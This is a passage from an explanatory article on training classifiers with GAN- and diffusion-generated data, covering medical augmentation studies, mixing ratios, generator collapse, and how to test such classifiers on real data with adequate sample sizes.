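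This nearly reverses the ranking for classifiers trained only on generated images, where low truncation led to very low accuracy and VQ-VAE-2 did better than BigGAN-deep. When the real images are still in the training set, they provide the variety, and adding unrealistic images can do harm. The gain may also be due to chance. It is about 100 of the 50,000 validation images, or 0.2 points, and Ravuri and Vinyals found that changing only the hardware and batch size could move accuracy by up to 0.4 points.

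A GAN seemed to help much more in a small medical study. Frid-Adar, Diamant and colleagues (2018), in *GAN-based Synthetic Medical Image Augmentation for increased CNN Performance*, had CT images of 182 liver lesions: 53 cysts, 64 metastases (malignant) and 65 hemangiomas (benign). They split the lesions by patient into three parts, and trained on two parts and tested on the third, in turn. Each classifier therefore learned from only about 120 lesions. The experiment had these steps:

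1. Train a small network on the real images alone. It reached 57% accuracy.
2. Add rotated, flipped, shifted and rescaled copies. Accuracy rose to 78.6% with 5,000 images and then stopped rising.
3. Train one DCGAN per type of lesion on those images, and add 3,000 of its samples to the training set. Accuracy rose to 85.7%.

| Lesion | Total | Correct with ordinary augmentation | Correct with GAN samples added |
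|---|---|---|---|
| Cyst | 53 | 52 | 53 |
| Metastasis | 64 | 44 | 52 |
| Hemangioma | 65 | 47 | 51 |
| All | 182 | 143 | 156 |

Most importantly, with generated data added, the classifier mistook 10 metastases for benign hemangiomas instead of 18. This gain came on top of ordinary augmentation, after adding more ordinary augmentation had stopped helping. The training set was tiny, and Zheng and colleagues expect GANs to be useful when data is that scarce.

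The evidence is still weak, because only 13 more of the 182 lesions were classified correctly and each accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points. Frid-Adar and colleagues also tried six amounts of generated data and reported the best one, apparently without a separate validation set, which makes the result look better than it would on new patients. The choice of GAN also mattered. A conditional GAN that learned all three lesion types together raised accuracy only to 81.3%.

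### When real examples are very few

Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data*, analysed classifiers with only a handful of real examples per class. They divide the space of inputs into K regions and look at those that contain real examples. Their limit on the classifier's error on real data grows with four things:

- its error on generated data;
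- the difference between its outputs for generated and real samples in the same region;
- how much its outputs vary within a region;
- the difference between the shares of real and generated samples in each region, weighted by the error on real examples there.

Generated samples should therefore be close to the real ones and varied enough to make the classifier's answers steady around them. The second item measures distance between the classifier's outputs, not between pixels. In the earlier example of a generator that gets only one corner pixel wrong, this distance is zero for a classifier that ignores that pixel.

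The limit also has a sampling term, which generated data can't remove. With 16 real images, four regions, 95% confidence and unlimited generated samples, this term alone is about 0.9, when the loss can't exceed 1. The theorem can guide the design of samples and training methods, but with so few images it guarantees almost nothing about accuracy.

### How much generated data to add

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, looked for the best mixing ratio. They minimise a weighted loss,

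(1 − λ) × (loss on real examples) + λ × (expected loss on generated data),

where λ between 0 and 1 corresponds to the share of generated samples. A larger λ makes the classifier depend less on the accidents of a small real sample, but pulls it towards the generator's mistakes. Their limit on the error is therefore U-shaped in λ, with the best value somewhere in the middle. If the generator is perfect, the best λ is 1, so one should generate as much as possible.

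For kernel ridge regression, a standard method for fitting smooth curves, they also derive that the best number of generated samples grows roughly as n^(3/4), where n is the number of real samples. Ten times as much real data therefore calls for only about six times as many generated samples. The best number is higher when the real data are noisier and lower when the generator is worse.

They found the U-shape in an experiment on outlining multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, using 100 real training scans and between 0.25 and 8 generated images per real one. The best ratio was about 2, and they recommend a ratio between 1 and 2. Their formula predicted 1.958 using the variance of the images on the original pixel scale, but 0.12 after the usual rescaling, so the close match is weak support for the formula.

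Their diffusion model had also learned from scans that the classifier never saw. In a second experiment, on CIFAR-10, the classifier had 500 real images and the generator had trained on a separate set of 50,000. Both generators could therefore add information that the classifier's own data lacked, so the recommended ratio may be too high for a generator trained only on that data.

The best ratio of generated to real images varies in the other results too. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment without standard augmentation, cDCGAN's samples helped most at six per real image and less beyond that. For Kua and Song's transformers on the CIFAR sets, the best ratio was 8, the highest they tried, while ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 did better with no generated images. The best ratio depends on the generator, the classifier and the amount of real data, so one has to find it by testing on real images.

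### Generators retrained on generated data

If generated images are used to train the next generator, errors can build up. Suppose each generator fits a bell curve to 100 numbers and draws 100 new ones for the next generator to fit. Each round reduces the variance by 1% on average, so after 100 rounds only about 37% of it remains. If every generator instead trains on the original 100 numbers plus 100 from the previous generator, the variance settles at about 99.7% of its starting value. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) ran such loops with real generators, including StyleGAN2 on photographs of faces. When each new generator trained only on the previous one's samples, the images lost quality or variety. Keeping the original photographs in the training set delayed the decline but didn't stop it, whereas adding enough new real data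 in every round could prevent it. However, *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their Own Data* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2024) proves that retraining with a fixed real data set can remain stable if the first generator is good enough and real data make up a large enough share of each training set.

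## How should such a classifier be checked before use?

For real images, nobody can verify the conditions that would guarantee a classifier's accuracy. Anyone who wants to use a classifier trained on generated samples therefore has to measure its accuracy on real, labelled data. A sound check has six steps:

1. Before training anything, split the real labelled data into a training set, a validation set and a test set, keeping all of one person's data in the same set. The generator and the classifier may learn only from the training set. If the generator had memorised test images, the classifier could meet copies of them in training and would look more accurate than it is.
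2. Train the generator on the training set, and the classifier on the generator's samples.
3. Train a second classifier on the real training set. An accuracy of 85% is poor if real training data give 95%, and good if they give 86%.
4. Use the real validation set to choose the type of network, the length of training and the decision threshold. A generated validation set can't reveal mistakes in regions that the generator missed.
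5. Run both classifiers on the test set once. Choosing the best of many classifiers on the test set rewards luck. If 20 classifiers all had a true accuracy of 90% and made independent mistakes, the best of them would score about 92% on 864 test items.
6. Work out the results for each class and each important subgroup, because a good average can hide a complete failure.

Nanevski, Mohebi and colleagues made the comparison in step 3 as part of a study of 11 generators on nine data sets, most of them medical (*Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care*, 2026). No generator was best throughout, so the check is still needed on each new data set, even after a good result on another.

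The comparison in step 3 should use the best classifier trained on real data, which may be a different type of network. In *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?* (2026), a paper on rare childhood diseases, the FaceNet network reached 13.3% accuracy with generated training images and 9.9% with real ones, but the DenseNet network reached 15.9% with real images and 11.5% with generated ones.

### How many real test items?

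If a classifier gets a share a of n independent test items right, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 √(a(1 − a)/n). To get a margin of m, one therefore needs

n = 1.96² a(1 − a)/m².

For an accuracy near 90% and a margin of 2 percentage points, the check needs 864 items. The product a(1 − a) is largest at a = ½, where the same margin needs 2,401 items, so 2,401 are enough for any accuracy.

| Test items | Margin at 90% accuracy | Margin at 50% accuracy |
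|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.3 points | 13.9 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 9.8 points |
| 864 | 2.0 points | 3.3 points |
| 2,401 | 1.2 points | 2.0 points |

The margin of error must be calculated separately for each class. A test set of 864 items in 17 equal classes has about 50 per class, so it estimates overall accuracy to within 2 percentage points but each class's accuracy only to within about 8. Rare classes and subgroups therefore need extra test items.

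Yan, Leung and Hui (2022), in *On Improving the Performance of Glitch Classification for Gravitational Wave Detection*, had only four test images for the rarest of 21 kinds of detector noise. They trained the same network five times on the same real images, and its F1 score for that class ranged from 0.667 to 1. The F1 score combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct. Missing two of the four images is enough to cause that difference.

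The formula also assumes that the items are independent. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) used a test set of 16,761 chest CT slices from only 187 patients. If a classifier tends to get all of a patient's slices right or all of them wrong, the margin of error at 90% accuracy is closer to 4 points than to the half a point the formula gives.

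Comparing two classifiers takes fewer items if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose both are about 90% accurate, and exactly one of them is right on 6% of the items. The margin of error for the difference in their accuracy is about 1.6 points with 864 shared items, compared with 2.8 points with a separate set of 864 for each.

### Treating generated data as real

Some users of generated data never see the real data, so they split the generated data into a training part and a test part. This can be badly misleading, as van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) found in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*. They used CTGAN, a conditional GAN for tables, on two artificial data sets (Moons and Circles) and three real ones: US census incomes, prostate cancer records (SEER) and Mexican Covid-19 records. The experiment had four steps:

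1. Train 20 copies of the generator on the same 5,000 records, each with a different random start.
2. Draw 5,000 records from each copy, and keep a fifth of them for testing.
3. Train a small neural network on the remaining records from one copy.
4. Score this network on that copy's test records, on test records from other copies, and on real records that no generator had seen.

The table gives the average scores, where 1 is perfect.

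| Data set | Real test data | Same generator's test data | Other generators' test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.775 | 0.892 | 0.753 |
| Circles | 0.508 | 0.819 | 0.506 |
| Census incomes | 0.785 | 0.784 | 0.775 |
| SEER | 0.711 | 0.877 | 0.769 |
| Covid-19 | 0.912 | 0.832 | 0.815 |
| Mean | 0.738 | 0.841 | 0.724 |

On Circles, the classifier was about as good as guessing, yet it scored 0.819 on test data from the same generator that produced its training data. An overfitted generator puts the same accidental patterns into the training and test records, so a classifier that learns them scores well. Test data from another copy of the generator has different accidental patterns, which removes most of this advantage. On the Covid-19 records, scores on both kinds of generated test data were too low, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct the error.

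Generated test data can also lead to the wrong choice of classifier. On SEER, logistic regression, a simple linear method, ranked first of seven classifiers on real test data, and a deep neural network ranked last. On the same generator's test data, logistic regression ranked fourth. Test data from five other generators gave exactly the same ranking as the real data, but scores varied so much between runs that the match may be partly luck.

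For training, van Breugel and colleagues propose a deep generative ensemble, which trains one classifier on each generator's data and averages the classifiers' predicted probabilities. They tested it on real data using AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Averaged over six data sets, the AUC was 0.889 with one generator, 0.920 with five and 0.929 with 20, compared with 0.927 for a classifier trained on real data. The last comparison slightly favors the ensemble, because the real-data classifier was a single network. Averaging 20 networks trained on the same generated data was enough to raise the AUC from 0.889 to 0.897.

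An ensemble also shows some of the uncertainty. Where the classifiers disagree, the generators have learned different things, so users should trust the prediction less. Networks trained on a single generated data set agree too much, even in regions with few real examples, because they share that generator's mistakes. But all the generators learn from the same records and have the same architecture. If none of them produces a certain kind of patient, all the classifiers may make the same wrong prediction with high confidence.

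### Evidence from medical and tabular data

Accuracy is not very informative when one class is rare. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the health records of 5,831 people in rural Korea, 48 of whom had a stroke diagnosis. Each test set contained only about five of the 48. Classifiers trained on real records were 99.2% accurate but found no strokes, the same result as always answering "no stroke". Classifiers trained on CTGAN's records were 89.1% accurate and found 20.4% of the strokes. At those rates, they would find about 10 of the 48 strokes in the whole group and raise about 600 false alarms.

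The generated records may have done little more than shift the decision threshold. For diabetes, they raised the share of cases found from 0.3% to 31.4%, but AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, rose only from 0.632 to 0.645. Lowering the threshold of the classifier trained on real data might have had much the same effect.

A classifier can also have high accuracy when it has learned nothing useful. *Hierarchical Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2026) reports a classifier that was 88.3% accurate on real data after training on generated data. Its F1 score was 0, so it found no positive cases, and its AUC was 0.49, about the same as guessing.

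Other results on real data are better. In *SynthCraft*, logistic regression on a US health survey had an AUC of 0.818 when trained on real data, 0.797 when trained on CTGAN's data and 0.781 when trained on data from another GAN, ADS-GAN. The pattern was similar across age and ethnic groups. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the true drop in AUC could be larger or zero.

The groups that a GAN underrepresents are hard to guess in advance. *MedEqualizer* (2025) compared three GANs trained on MIMIC-III, a collection of US intensive-care records. CTGAN produced too few white patients who survived, especially older women, while HealthGAN got the same groups nearly right. On the Covid-19 records used by van Breugel and colleagues, a classifier trained on one generator's data was comparable to the real-data classifier overall but did worse for most small groups. The ensemble did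 better than the real-data classifier for these groups. The review *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* warns that adding generated data to real data can also harm minority groups while improving overall results.

*Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* reports that the AUC gap between racial groups was about 0.014 for two classifiers trained on generated X-rays and 0.030 to 0.075 for those trained on real ones. A gap can also shrink because the classifier does worse on the best-served group, so each group's score matters more than the gap.

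When a group has very few real test cases, a generated test set might give a better estimate of a classifier's performance than the real one. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, tested this on 32 groups of intensive-care patients, defined by age, sex and ethnicity. They computed a reference AUC from 80% of the real patients in each group and used the other 20% as the small test set that a hospital might have. For predicting deaths in MIMIC-III, the AUC from the small real sets differed from the reference by 0.142 on average, and the AUC from generated patients differed by 0.081. Across all tasks, the best generator gave a closer estimate than the small real set in 72% to 84% of the groups.

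This comparison favours the generator, because it was trained on data from the patients who supplied the reference. A hospital with only the small set couldn't train such a generator. The study also found that generated data can work well for training a classifier but less well for testing one. With a diffusion model called TimeDiff, switching from real to generated training data changed the AUC by only 0.003 on one task, but making the same switch in the test data changed it by 0.019.

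The chest CT study by Ibrahim and colleagues has the same overlap between reference and generator. It measured errors in the Matthews correlation coefficient, a score from −1 to 1 that takes rare classes into account. For groups with fewer than 1,500 real test slices, the error was 0.081 with generated test sets and 0.183 with real ones. For larger groups, it was 0.178 with generated sets and 0.070 with real ones. The classifiers in both studies were trained on real data, so neither study tests the case where a classifier and its test data share a generator's mistakes.

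### Further checks

A classifier trained on real data can check whether generated samples match their labels. In Yan and colleagues' study, such a classifier agreed with up to 99.35% of the labels. In the chest CT study, classifiers agreed with the requested sex for about 85% of the images, but with the requested age group for only 33% to 37%, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five groups. The age classifier's own errors may explain part of the low agreement on age, but the result still casts doubt on a generated test set of, say, women over 80. Even high agreement doesn't show that the samples are varied enough.

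A detector newly trained to tell generated samples from real ones can pick up harmless differences or miss important ones. The samples that are hardest to detect also aren't necessarily the best test data. In the intensive-care study, TimeDiff's records were the hardest to detect, but another generator's records gave more accurate test results.

If people will act on a classifier's probabilities, the probabilities should be calibrated, so that about 80% of the real cases given an 80% chance of disease have the disease. Generated training sets often contain equal numbers of each class, which distorts these probabilities. Suppose half of the generated patients are ill but only 1% of real ones are. An output of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in the generated data, but the odds in the real population are 99 times lower, at 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. This correction is right only if the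 generator reproduces each class faithfully, so one still has to compare the probabilities with real outcomes, in each subgroup if there are enough cases. Decision thresholds should be chosen on real data for the same reason. In the chest CT study, the best threshold was 0.24 on real validation data and 0.09 on generated data.

Reweighting is meant to correct the generated data using the density ratio p_data(x)/p_g(x), which equals D*(x)/(1 − D*(x)) for the best discriminator D*. Weighting each generated sample's loss by this ratio makes the average loss equal the average over real data, provided that the generator covers all of it. For the coin generator that produces 80% heads, the weights are 0.625 for heads and 2.5 for tails, which brings the share of heads back to 50%. Weighting also reduces precision, so 1,000 weighted tosses are only about as precise as 640 unweighted ones. To correct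 wrong labels as well, the discriminator must take the labels as input.

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* notes that reweighting fails if the training distribution doesn't cover the real one. Where p_g is zero, there are no samples to reweight. If a generator omits 30% of the real data, the ideal weights average 0.7 instead of 1, but no choice of weights can recover the missing data. The problem is worse for most image GANs, because a good discriminator outputs nearly 0 for every generated sample. All the weights are then close to zero, and the differences between them are mostly noise.

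### When no real labels are available

Real inputs can reveal classifier errors even without labels. If two classifiers disagree on 12% of the inputs, their error rates add up to at least 12%, so at least one classifier is wrong on 6% or more. Classifiers trained on different generators' data are well suited to this test. If they agree, they may still be making the same mistakes.

If no real data is available, one can test a classifier on samples from generators other than the one that produced its training data. A poor result is a warning. When several classifiers are tested this way, their ranking may hold on real data, as it did on SEER, but their accuracy may not. The test also can't rule out failure on cases that all the generators miss.

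Generated data can make a few real labels more useful for estimating a classifier's error. Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, divide the input space into regions around the labelled examples. They take the classifier's error on generated samples and subtract a term for how much the classifier's loss differs between real and generated samples in the same region. After further corrections for chance, this gives a lower limit on the true error, so it can justify rejecting a classifier but not approving one. The theorem behind this limit assumes that generated samples fall into the regions in the same proportions as real data. The method estimates those proportions from the generator, so mode collapse can make the result misleading.

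It is often simpler to label some real cases and test the classifier on them. If it gets all 100 of 100 randomly chosen cases right, its error rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. If it gets 90 right, its estimated accuracy is 90%, with a margin of about 6 points.
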